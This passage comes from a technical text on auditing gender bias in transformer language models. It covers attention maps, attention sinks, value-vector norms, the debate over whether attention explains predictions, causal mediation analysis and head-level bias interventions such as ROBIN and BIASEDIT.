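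The two prompts have the same length and differ in one word, so position alone can't explain the difference in attention. But this is a single pair with one continuation per prompt. Swapping "doctor" and "nurse" would show whether the head follows the occupation. Replacing them with "man" and "woman" would show whether it also does ordinary gender matching, which a language model needs. The attention map can't show whether the model would have written the same text without this head.

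### Finding similar contexts with exBERT

An attention map shows what a head does in one sentence. exBERT, a tool by Hoover and colleagues, searches for other sentences in which the same heads produce similar results. The procedure has four steps.

1. Prepare a reference corpus by labelling every token with its part of speech, its grammatical role and whether it belongs to a name, then run the model on the corpus.
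2. Enter a sentence and choose a layer, a token and one or more heads. The user can also hide the token behind a mask, so that the model has to infer it.
3. Search the corpus for the 50 tokens at which the chosen heads' outputs are most similar.
4. Read the histograms, which count the labels of the 50 matched tokens and of the tokens to which they gave the most weight.

For the search, exBERT rescales the output of each head at the chosen token and joins the results into one long vector,

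$$E = (\tilde h_0, \tilde h_1, \dots, \tilde h_{n-1})$$

with zeros in place of any head the user didn't select. It then ranks the corpus tokens by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Because these vectors are outputs, the search reflects what the heads copied as well as where they attended. A separate search uses the token's own vector instead.

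Hoover and colleagues demonstrate this on BERT with the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city." They number layers and heads from zero, so head 2-0 is the first head in layer 2. They used this head to search their reference corpus, *The Wizard of Oz*, for matches to "of". In all 50 matches, the head put the most weight on the next word. The matches also tended to be prepositions followed by a possessive, such as "his" or "its".

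They conclude that the head has learned to look for possessives after prepositions. A simpler explanation is that the head copies information about the next word, which here is "her", so the closest matches would be places where the next word is similar. The search also selects matches for their similarity to the chosen token, so 50 out of 50 is not the head's rate over the whole corpus. An auditor would need a random sample of tokens to estimate that rate.

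In the other example, "din" is the direct object of "escape". With "escape" masked, the token's vector at layer 5 had only begun to resemble a verb. A search using all the heads in that layer already matched mostly verbs, and in 18 of the 50 matches the most attended token was the verb's direct object. No single head was responsible for this. A search using the six heads that gave "din" the most weight didn't reproduce the pattern either, and its matches mostly attended to the object of a preposition. Using heads 6 and 9 together did produce matches that attended to direct objects, though some attended to words like "the" instead.

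A pattern can be spread over several heads, so an auditor who checks them one by one may miss it. But the more combinations the auditor tries, the more likely one is to fit by chance. A single layer with twelve heads has 66 pairs and 4,095 combinations of one or more heads. If a combination fits one sentence, the auditor should test it on sentences that weren't used to choose it.

Since both examples are about grammar, an auditor looking for a social bias would have to add labels for occupations and gender, and use a larger and more varied corpus than one children's novel. They could then mask the pronoun in "The nurse said that she was tired" and count how many of the 50 closest contexts involve women. The count is only informative when compared with the share of women in the whole corpus.

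### The attention sink

In many attention maps, the thickest lines lead to the first token. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, an earlier paper on the same tool, Vig (2019) noticed this in GPT-2 and interpreted it as a null pattern, which appears when the text doesn't contain what the head responds to. The first token in such maps is the attention sink that Salvatore and colleagues disrupted in their recall experiments.

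A sink is useful to a head because softmax weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. Suppose a head responds to apostrophes and the text has five tokens, none of them an apostrophe. If all five scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.2, and the head adds an irrelevant average of their values to the residual stream. If the first token's score is 5 instead, that token gets 97% of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing as long as the token's value vector is short. If one of the other tokens were an apostrophe with a score of 8, it would get 95% of the weight and the first token would get 5%.

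Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head of this kind in Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special marker that opens every text. In their example, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

They argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing, in which repeated mixing makes the tokens' vectors so similar that the model loses information. A head that attends to the sink leaves the vectors nearly unchanged, which slows the mixing. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker.

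Removing the marker can break a model, which makes that test less convincing. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the prediction error (the loss) from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may therefore result from general damage to the model.

Their other evidence is stronger. If sinks counteract mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer passages. Among small models trained on the same total amount of text, those trained on passages of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer passages had many. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. These results fit the over-mixing account but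 don't prove it, since the three Llama models differ in more than their need to limit mixing.

### Newer designs with smaller sinks

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that a standard model gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, identify it as a model with 15 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues added a gate to each head, which multiplies the mixture of values $r_i$ by numbers between 0 and 1:

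$$r'_i = r_i \odot \sigma(W_\theta x_i)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the matrix $W_\theta$ is learned in training. When the gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing wherever it attends, so it no longer needs a sink. The average share of attention on the first token fell to 4.8%, and in the layer where it had been 83%, it fell to 4%. Each head needs its own gate. Rizwan and colleagues report that the average was still 30.1% when all heads shared one gate.

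Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. An auditor would find ordinary attention maps in only about a quarter of the layers. A gated model can also still have an attention sink. Rizwan and colleagues trained their own models with about a million parameters, and the gate did not remove the sink. That result may not carry over to large models, but an auditor can easily check by measuring the share of attention that goes to the first token.

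### Why GPT-2's heads attend to the first token

Over-mixing is a possible reason for a model to have sinks, but it doesn't explain how a particular model produces them. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this in the smallest GPT-2. In GPT-2, queries and keys include learned constants, $b_Q$ and $b_K$, which many newer models leave out. Multiplying out the dot product gives

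$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

Adding a term that is the same for every $j$ doesn't change the softmax output, so only two of these terms affect where token $i$ attends. The term $(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$ depends on both tokens, while $b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j)$ depends only on token $j$ and so shifts its score equally for every token that can attend to it. This second term was far larger for the first token than for any other.

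This happens because the first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position's encoding into a vector with three very large entries, the same entries that $b_Q$ and $W_K$ together amplify the most. An experiment to confirm this changed one component at a time on 300 short texts (ordinary sentences, maths problems and computer code) and measured the average weight on the first token.

| Change to the model | Weight on the first token |
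|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's word vector | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Set $b_Q$ to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip the feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Zero the parts of $W_K$ that read the three large entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random parts of $W_K$ | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, then, the sink comes from the position rather than the word in it. Some of the sink remains after most of these changes, so other components must contribute too. Ran-Milo and colleagues also note that models without $b_Q$, positional encodings or feed-forward networks still develop sinks. Sinks must form differently in those models, so a correction that works in GPT-2 may do nothing elsewhere.

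The same distinction is useful for words in the middle of a sentence. If "nurse" has a high score for every later token, the large weight "she" gives it isn't specific to the pronoun. An auditor can check this without algebra by comparing the weights that all later tokens give to "nurse".

### Allowing for the sink

Removing the opening marker can damage the model, so the auditor should leave it in place and report its weight separately. Suppose "she" gives the opening marker a weight of 0.90, "nurse" 0.06, "doctor" 0.02 and everything else 0.02. If the auditor leaves out the marker and rescales the rest, the weight of "nurse" becomes 0.60. Rescaling makes it easier to compare "nurse" with "doctor", but it also makes a nearly inactive head look active, so the auditor should report both the original and rescaled weights.

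The word under study should not be the first token in a test prompt. If a GPT-2 prompt has no opening marker and starts with "Nurses", that word would collect the sink's weight. In BERT, commas, full stops and the special token that separates two passages can also behave like sinks.

### The size of what a head copies

BertViz, in the version that Vig described, showed queries and keys but left the value vectors for future work. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, take them into account by measuring the length of what a head copies from each token. The contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ is

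$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

Suppose a head at "she" gives a weight of 0.7 to a full stop and 0.2 to "nurse", and the length of $W_O v_j$ is 0.5 for the full stop and 4 for "nurse". The weighted lengths are 0.35 and 0.8, so "nurse" contributes more to the head's output even though its weight is smaller.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The separator token had some of the largest weights but contributed little. Larger weights on it went with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69 across heads and passages). The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary words (−0.06). Weights are therefore most misleading for special tokens and punctuation. They can still be misleading for ordinary words, because vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around the average.

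Rare words also had longer vectors than common ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the average length of its vectors. If an audit uses names and one group's names are rarer in the training text, those names may contribute more at the same attention weight, and the auditor could mistake an effect of frequency for one of ethnicity. Choosing names of similar frequency reduces this risk.

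Kobayashi and colleagues also compared both measures with human judgements of which German and English words correspond in a translation. The contributions matched these judgements better than the weights did. But a long vector can still have little effect, because another long vector pointing in the opposite direction can cancel it out, or later layers may not use it.

### Can attention explain an answer?

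Researchers used to present attention weights as explanations without testing them. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights explain an answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different answer. They tested both expectations on recurrent networks that read text in both directions and have one attention layer on top. The tasks included classifying film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

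Jain and Wallace ranked the words in each text by attention weight and by how strongly the prediction reacts to a small change in each word (the gradient). Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.37 for long film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. The results were similar when they measured importance by deleting words one at a time. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, $\tau$ for film reviews was about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the low agreement, because by the time attention is applied, each word's vector may contain information from all the others.

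They then kept the rest of the network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights, 100 times per text, often made little difference to the prediction. They also used an optimisation procedure to search for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 on classification tasks, and often found very different ones. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the same probability that the review was negative. Texts that the model classified as positive for diabetes were an exception, probably because a few telling words determine the prediction in those cases.

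Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that nobody had trained a model that would produce these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. A film review averages 179 tokens and the answer is only yes or no, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

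They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by setting all attention weights equal. On news topics, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Results on such a task can't settle the dispute, so they dropped the news and newsgroup datasets. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary between training runs. The weights varied a lot for texts without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the alternative weights for those texts less remarkable.

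Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. This worked on all four remaining datasets, but the weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the original model's, Wiegreffe and Pinter passed them to a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table shows that network's F1 scores.

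| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights contain information about which words matter. It performed worse with the alternative weights than with equal weights on both kinds of film review. The exception was anaemia, where the alternative weights had stayed closer to the originals.

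This shows that trained attention isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the original model reached its answer because of those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish between a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, and a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its answer. They accept that their results are a reason for caution for anyone who wants to use attention as the one faithful explanation. An auditor needs a faithful explanation, because an attention map of a biased-looking sentence will suggest a plausible story about prejudice.

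Whether alternative weights exist may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence implies another, but the method did not produce different weights for those tasks.

None of these experiments used a transformer with many layers. In deeper models, the problem of mixed vectors is at least as serious, and a head that puts a large weight on "nurse" in a middle layer might be retrieving information about the doctor. Attention rollout tracks this mixing through the layers, but it ignores the size and content of the value vectors.

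### Turning a map into a hypothesis

What an attention map can give an auditor is a hypothesis worth testing. For Vig's example, it might be: "This head draws more on the occupation that fits the pronoun's stereotype, and this influences whom the model takes the pronoun to mean." The auditor can check several consequences without changing the model:

- The pattern should hold for many occupations, and when the two people swap places in the sentence.
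- It should remain after the auditor sets the sink aside and multiplies the weights by the lengths of the value vectors.
- It should be strongest for the occupations with the strongest bias in the outputs.

If the head fails these checks, the auditor can set this hypothesis aside without running interventions. If it passes, the auditor still doesn't know whether the head influences the model, because a head's attention can closely follow a stereotype while its output has no effect on the rest of the model. Intervention tests of that influence should also include some heads with unremarkable attention maps, since a small attention weight on a long value vector can have a large effect.

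## Finding the heads that carry a bias and altering them

To find out whether a model's output depends on an attention head, an auditor has to change the head and measure the model's output again. The crudest change sets the head's output to zero. A finer one replaces it with the output the head would have produced on a slightly different input, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers have used both methods to rank heads by their influence on a bias, and have then altered the top-ranked heads to reduce it. The rankings depend heavily on the test sentences, and the alterations have helped on some benchmarks but not on others.

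### Causal mediation analysis

The finer kind of change comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied to GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their medical example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which may affect the disease too. Aspirin is then a mediator, because part of the drug's total effect passes through it. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug and an attention head corresponds to the aspirin. This effect is easier to study in models than in patients, because a researcher can run the same sentence with and without the change but can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

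For the attention heads, they used WinoBias sentences about two occupations and cut them off after the pronoun, as in "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The bias ratio compares the two:

$$y = \frac{P(\text{anti-stereotypical continuation})}{P(\text{stereotypical continuation})} = \frac{P(\text{was screaming})}{P(\text{was caring})}$$

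A value of $y$ below 1 means that the model gives the stereotypical reading a higher probability. (For continuations of several tokens, $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.) If the researcher changes "she" to "he", a model that associates nurses with women will give the farmer reading more probability, and $y$ will rise. The total effect is the proportional change in $y$.

To get the indirect effect of one head, the researcher leaves "she" in the prompt but gives that head the attention weights it has when the prompt contains "he". The direct effect reverses this: the prompt contains "he", and the head keeps its weights from the "she" prompt. Writing $A_h$ for the head's weights,

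$$TE = \frac{y(\text{he})}{y(\text{she})} - 1, \qquad NIE_h = \frac{y(\text{she};\, A_h^{\text{he}})}{y(\text{she})} - 1, \qquad NDE_h = \frac{y(\text{he};\, A_h^{\text{she}})}{y(\text{she})} - 1$$

The letter N stands for "natural", the usual name for effects defined this way. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Pronoun in the prompt | Source of the head's weights | $y$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
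| she | she | 0.25 | (baseline) |
| he | he | 1.00 | Total: 3.0 |
| she | he | 0.30 | Indirect: 0.2 |
| he | she | 0.95 | Direct: 2.8 |

This head accounts for 0.2 of a total effect of 3, or about 7%. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but they don't always, because a head's influence can depend on what the other heads are doing. In GPT-2, the two effects did approximately add up to the total.

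The intervention replaces only the attention weights and keeps the value vectors, so it measures the effect of where a head attends, not of what it copies. The pronoun is the last word of the prompt, and the causal mask stops earlier words from attending to it, so only the weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence can differ.

### How few heads it took

The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, and replacing the weights of ten of them had as large an effect as replacing all 144. Vig and colleagues chose the ten by starting with the most influential head and repeatedly adding whichever head increased the effect most. The first six came from layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the model. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, which partly explains why ten heads could match the full set.

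Of the three strongest heads, head 10 in layer 5 attended to the occupation that fits the pronoun's stereotype, another to the words just after that occupation, and the third to the other occupation. Vig had already linked head 10 to pronouns in 2019 by inspecting attention maps. An auditor who searched attention maps only for lines from "she" to "nurse" would probably have missed the head that attends to the words just after "nurse".

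The heads seemed to act mostly independently. When Vig and colleagues measured each head's indirect effect separately, the sum was within about 11% of the effect of changing all the heads at once. The effects of individual neurons (single entries in the model's internal vectors) did not add up this way. In a separate test, the researchers changed "nurse" to "man" in prompts such as "The nurse said that". In the smallest GPT-2, the neurons' separate effects added up to 4, while changing them all together had an effect of 112. The most influential neurons were in the word vectors and the first layer, not the middle of the model.

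Most of the effect of 112 isn't stereotyping. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", so $y$ was 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ was 13.1. The total effect is about 93, largely because "man" determines the pronoun by definition. A head or neuron with a large share of this effect may only be carrying the meaning of the word "man".

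The figures for attention have a different weakness, which is that Vig and colleagues filtered the sentences before the main analysis. They removed those in which changing the pronoun had the opposite effect from the stereotype, and then the quarter of the rest with the weakest effects. This left 87 of 160 sentences for the smallest GPT-2. The average total effect was 0.25 on those sentences and 0.12 on all 160. For the largest GPT-2, it was 1.05 with the filter and 0.66 without it. Larger models showed more bias either way, but the ranking of heads describes the sentences on which the model behaved stereotypically. In BERT, the effects were concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations and spread out under another.

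### Three searches of the same model

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of finding heads that carry gender bias in the smallest GPT-2. They paired each of 5,083 prompts, such as "The nurse said that", with a version about a man or a woman. They replaced components' outputs at the last position, where the model predicts the pronoun.

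Their first method was mediation analysis, which tests heads one at a time and keeps the ten strongest. The second, automated circuit discovery, tests the connections between components and discards those that make no difference to the prediction. Their own method, DiffMask+, learns a number between 0 and 1 for each head that sets how far to replace its output. It is trained to change the pronoun a lot while altering few heads and leaving the model's other predictions alone. This can catch combinations of heads that testing them one at a time would miss, and it takes much less computation than testing every combination.

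Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods. Most of the selected heads were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle. Chintam and colleagues suspect that the test sentences explain the difference. A WinoBias sentence requires the model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, while "The nurse said that" only requires it to carry gender information from the occupation to the end of the sentence. One study also replaced attention weights, while the other replaced whole outputs. Either way, talking about a model's "gender heads" makes little sense without naming the task and the intervention.

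A good way to test a ranking is to train only the top heads and see whether the bias falls. Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned parts of the model on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They measured bias on WinoBias and on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. They also measured perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 24 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens. The table shows percentage changes from the original model.

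| Part trained | Improvement on CrowS-Pairs | Improvement on WinoBias | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | 44.2 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 17.0 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 3.5 | 1.4 | 16.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8 | 0.9 | 17.5 |

On CrowS-Pairs, training the selected heads clearly worked better than training random ones. On WinoBias, training random heads worked at least as well, and none of the three results for sets of ten heads showed a statistically significant change. So ranking the heads helped with one measure of gender bias but apparently not with the other.

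### Ranking heads by gradient

Replacing heads one at a time requires a separate run for each head, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them. In *Bias A-head?*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023) avoid these separate runs. They multiply each head's output by a number $m_h$, which is 1 in the normal model and would be 0 if the head were switched off, and calculate how quickly a bias score changes as $m_h$ moves away from 1. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this slope for all the heads.

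The bias score is the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, which compares the vectors of words in the model's final layer. Let $A$ be a set of female words, such as "she", and $B$ a set of male words. The association of a word $w$ with women rather than men is its average cosine similarity to the first set minus its average similarity to the second:

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

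If $X$ contains words stereotypically linked to women and $Y$ words linked to men, the score and the slope for head $h$ are

$$L = \frac{\left|\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)\right|}{\operatorname{sd}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}, \qquad b_h = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h}$$

A positive $b_h$ means that turning the head down slightly would weaken the stereotype. BERT's score was 1.35. If one of its heads had a slope of 0.05 (an invented figure), switching the head off should lower the score to 1.30, but only if the slope stays constant from 1 to 0. This isn't guaranteed, because later layers respond to the change in complicated ways. The slopes are best used to shortlist heads to switch off and measure properly.

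Both BERT and the smallest GPT-2 have 144 heads. Most had slopes near zero, but a few, spread over all the layers, had much higher ones. To check the ranking, Yang and colleagues changed sentences such as "women are emotional" to "men are emotional" and measured how much the attention between "emotional" and the gendered word changed. In BERT, this attention changed significantly more in heads with positive slopes than in heads with negative ones. They also report that masking a small set of heads with high slopes lowered the measured bias with little damage to the model.

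SEAT measures how similar vectors are, so a high-scoring head could shape the vectors without affecting what the model writes. Short word lists also limit the analysis of race, which used only three pairs of group words and ten stereotype words, while the analysis of gender used 222 pairs of gendered words. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) raises the further question of whether a head-level score can single out the source of a bias at all.

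### ROBIN: choosing the heads

Switching off a head removes everything it does, including functions unrelated to bias. In July 2026, Jahan introduced ROBIN (Repair Of Bias via INtervention), a method that selects heads and then removes only part of their output.

The selection uses WinoBias pairs that differ only in their gendered pronouns. For each text $x^{(i)}$, ROBIN computes how strongly the probability of the pronouns reacts to small changes in a head's attention weights. With $N$ pairs there are $2N$ texts, and the calculation is

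$$g_h^{(i)} = \left\lVert \nabla_{A_h}\!\left(-\log p(x^{(i)})\right) \right\rVert_2, \qquad G_h = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i g_h^{(i)}, \qquad C_h = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \left(g_h^{(i)}\right)^2$$

$G_h$ is the average reaction and $C_h$ the average squared reaction. Suppose one head has reactions of 2, 2, 2 and 2 to four texts and another has 0, 0, 0 and 8. Both averages are 2, but the average squares are 4 and 16, so $C_h$ favours heads that react strongly to a few texts. ROBIN puts the two measures on a common scale by subtracting the mean over all heads and dividing by the standard deviation, an operation written $z$, and adds them:

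$$F_h = z(G_h) + z(C_h)$$

It then selects the heads with the highest $F_h$, twenty in the main experiment.

This score averages the reactions to both versions of each pair rather than comparing "he" with "she", so a head that matters equally for predicting either pronoun will score highly. The method is therefore likely to pick out heads that help predict pronouns in general, whether or not they treat men and women differently.

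### ROBIN: removing four directions

ROBIN compares the genders in its second stage. For each selected head, it takes up to 400 pairs and averages the head's output in each text over the positions where the two texts differ. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector showing how the pronoun changes the head's output. Jahan found that these difference vectors spanned several directions, so ROBIN stacks them into a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the differences are largest. It keeps the top four as the rows of a matrix $V_h$.

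From then on, whenever the model processes text, ROBIN removes the part of the head's output $x_h$ that lies along those four directions:

$$x'_h = x_h - V_h^\top V_h\, x_h$$

In an invented example, a head's output is (5, 0, 2) and the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their dot product is 3, so the part of the output along that direction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), or (1.8, 2.4, 0). Subtracting it leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2), which has no component in the unwanted direction. Zeroing the head would instead leave (0, 0, 0). In BERT and GPT-2, a head's output has 64 entries, so removing four directions leaves 60 dimensions unchanged.

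Jahan compared ROBIN with zeroing whole heads in four models. All results below are for twenty heads, and the zeroing results use the heads with the highest $G_h$.

| Model | Gap before | Gap, heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Perplexity before | Perplexity, heads zeroed | Perplexity, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
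| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

BERT's WinoBias gap fell by more than half, with no loss in its ability to predict text. The two methods differ most in DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of GPT-2, where zeroing more than doubled the perplexity. DistilGPT-2 has only 72 heads, so zeroing twenty removes over a quarter of them. Perplexities are comparable only within the BERT models or within the GPT-2 models, because BERT fills in hidden words.

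The different rankings shared 15 to 20 of their top 20 heads in every model, so most of the difference between the methods must come from how they alter the heads rather than which heads they choose. ROBIN makes the models 7 to 11% slower. Altering eight or ten heads achieved much of the reduction in the gap and would slow the models less.

In the two distilled models, zeroing heads reduced the gap more than ROBIN did. But the gap is an absolute difference between probabilities, so it can also shrink when a damaged model gives less probability to every pronoun. If "he" falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and "she" from 0.3 to 0.1, the gap drops from 30 points to 10, although "he" is still twice as likely as "she". A ratio such as $y$ would not change. An auditor who switches off heads should report both a difference and a ratio.

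### What the ROBIN results leave open

Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, estimate the four directions and measure the result. The repair may therefore be fitted to the wording of WinoBias, and a proper test needs separate sentences for each step. StereoSet was the only check on other sentences. Its scores rose for some combinations of model and kind of stereotype and fell for others, but the overall score rose in all four models after ROBIN, by 0.7 to 1.5 points, which is slightly further from neutrality. The results have no confidence intervals, so these rises could be due to chance, but either way they aren't evidence of a broad reduction in stereotyping.

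The four directions also describe how the head's output differs between "he" and "she", and much of that difference is ordinary grammar. Removing them might make the model worse at choosing "he" after "The king said that". Such errors would barely affect perplexity on Wikipedia text, since few of the words are pronouns whose gender the sentence has already determined. An auditor can test for them directly with sentences about kings, mothers and named people. Removing four random directions from the same heads would also help show whether the choice of directions matters.

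Jahan doesn't claim to have found the cause of the bias, and describes ROBIN's output as candidate locations plus an intervention with measurable effects.

### When switching things off changes almost nothing

D'Souza's April 2026 thesis, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, reports much more discouraging results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza first looked for single neurons in GPT-2 that were far more active for stereotypical words than for anti-stereotypical or unrelated ones. Some of the activation ratios exceeded 700,000, probably because the denominators were close to zero. Switching off the top 100 neurons of each type, one by one, changed the likelihood of the stereotypical word by 0.03% or less on average, and in 41 to 51% of cases it made that word more likely.

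In the second experiment, D'Souza trained a classifier on the outputs of all the attention heads. Given a pair of StereoSet sentences, the classifier had to identify the stereotypical one, and it was right about 73% of the time with GPT-2 and 80% with Llama. D'Souza used Shapley values to rank the heads by their contribution to the classifier's accuracy, and then ranked individual entries within the top heads' outputs. Removing about 5% of the entries lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance.

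Setting those entries to zero inside the language models barely changed their preferences, even though the search appeared to have found the source of the stereotypes. GPT-2's stereotype score fell from 55.97 to 55.85 and Llama's from 58.22 to 57.68, where 50 means no preference.

D'Souza argues that the stereotype is a direction in the residual stream to which many components contribute. If the deleted entries supply half of the signal, the other half still reaches the output. Later heads can also recover the signal from the original word vectors. In GPT-2, a classifier given only those word vectors was right 73% of the time, as often as the one given the heads' outputs.

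That last result could also have a less interesting explanation. One StereoSet pair contrasts "dirty" with "clean", and a classifier could do fairly well by learning that the insulting word usually belongs to the stereotype. The entries it relied on would then encode insults rather than the model's preference for them, and there would be no reason to expect that deleting those entries would change the preference. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, the information a classifier can extract from a head doesn't necessarily drive the model's output.

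The thesis doesn't directly contradict ROBIN. The thesis zeroed scattered entries inside the top heads, whereas ROBIN removes whole directions, and the thesis did not measure the WinoBias gap. On StereoSet, which both studies used, neither intervention had much effect. The results suggest that altering a few heads can change how a small model handles pronouns without changing the wider range of stereotypes it has learned.

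### Later and larger models

BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019, so the heads found in them are now of historical interest. The methods still apply to newer models with public weights, but the findings may not. Yang and colleagues extended their gradient scores to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For later models, the evidence has shifted some attention from heads to the feed-forward networks.

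Xu, Xu and colleagues traced bias through language models with a method adapted from research on where models store facts (*BIASEDIT*, 2025). They found that the feed-forward networks in several early and late layers substantially influenced bias, so they left the attention heads alone and edited feed-forward weights near the end of each model. They edited the last three layers of Mistral 7B, the last two of Llama 3 8B and the second-to-last layer of Gemma 2B. Small additional networks calculate the edits, and are trained to make a stereotypical sentence and its opposite equally probable while keeping the probability of a nonsense sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys", unchanged.

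The table shows the results for gender on StereoSet. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsense one.

| Model | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Language score before | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 69.25 | 48.59 | 94.57 | −4.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.19 | 46.24 | 93.60 | −8.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.25 | 49.18 | 95.81 | −13.42 |

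These reductions in stereotype scores are far larger than those ROBIN or the thesis achieved. Xu and colleagues say that the edits have little or no impact on general ability, but Llama 3 preferred nonsense in about 18% of cases after the edit, up from about 4%. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also dropped from 70.0 to 65.2, while its results on two other general tests fell by less than two points. When they replaced the key words with synonyms, the edit moved Mistral's gender score further from neutral, from 48.2 to 58.2. The editing networks also seem to calculate each edit from the test sentences, which would make the main results look better than those of an edit made in advance.

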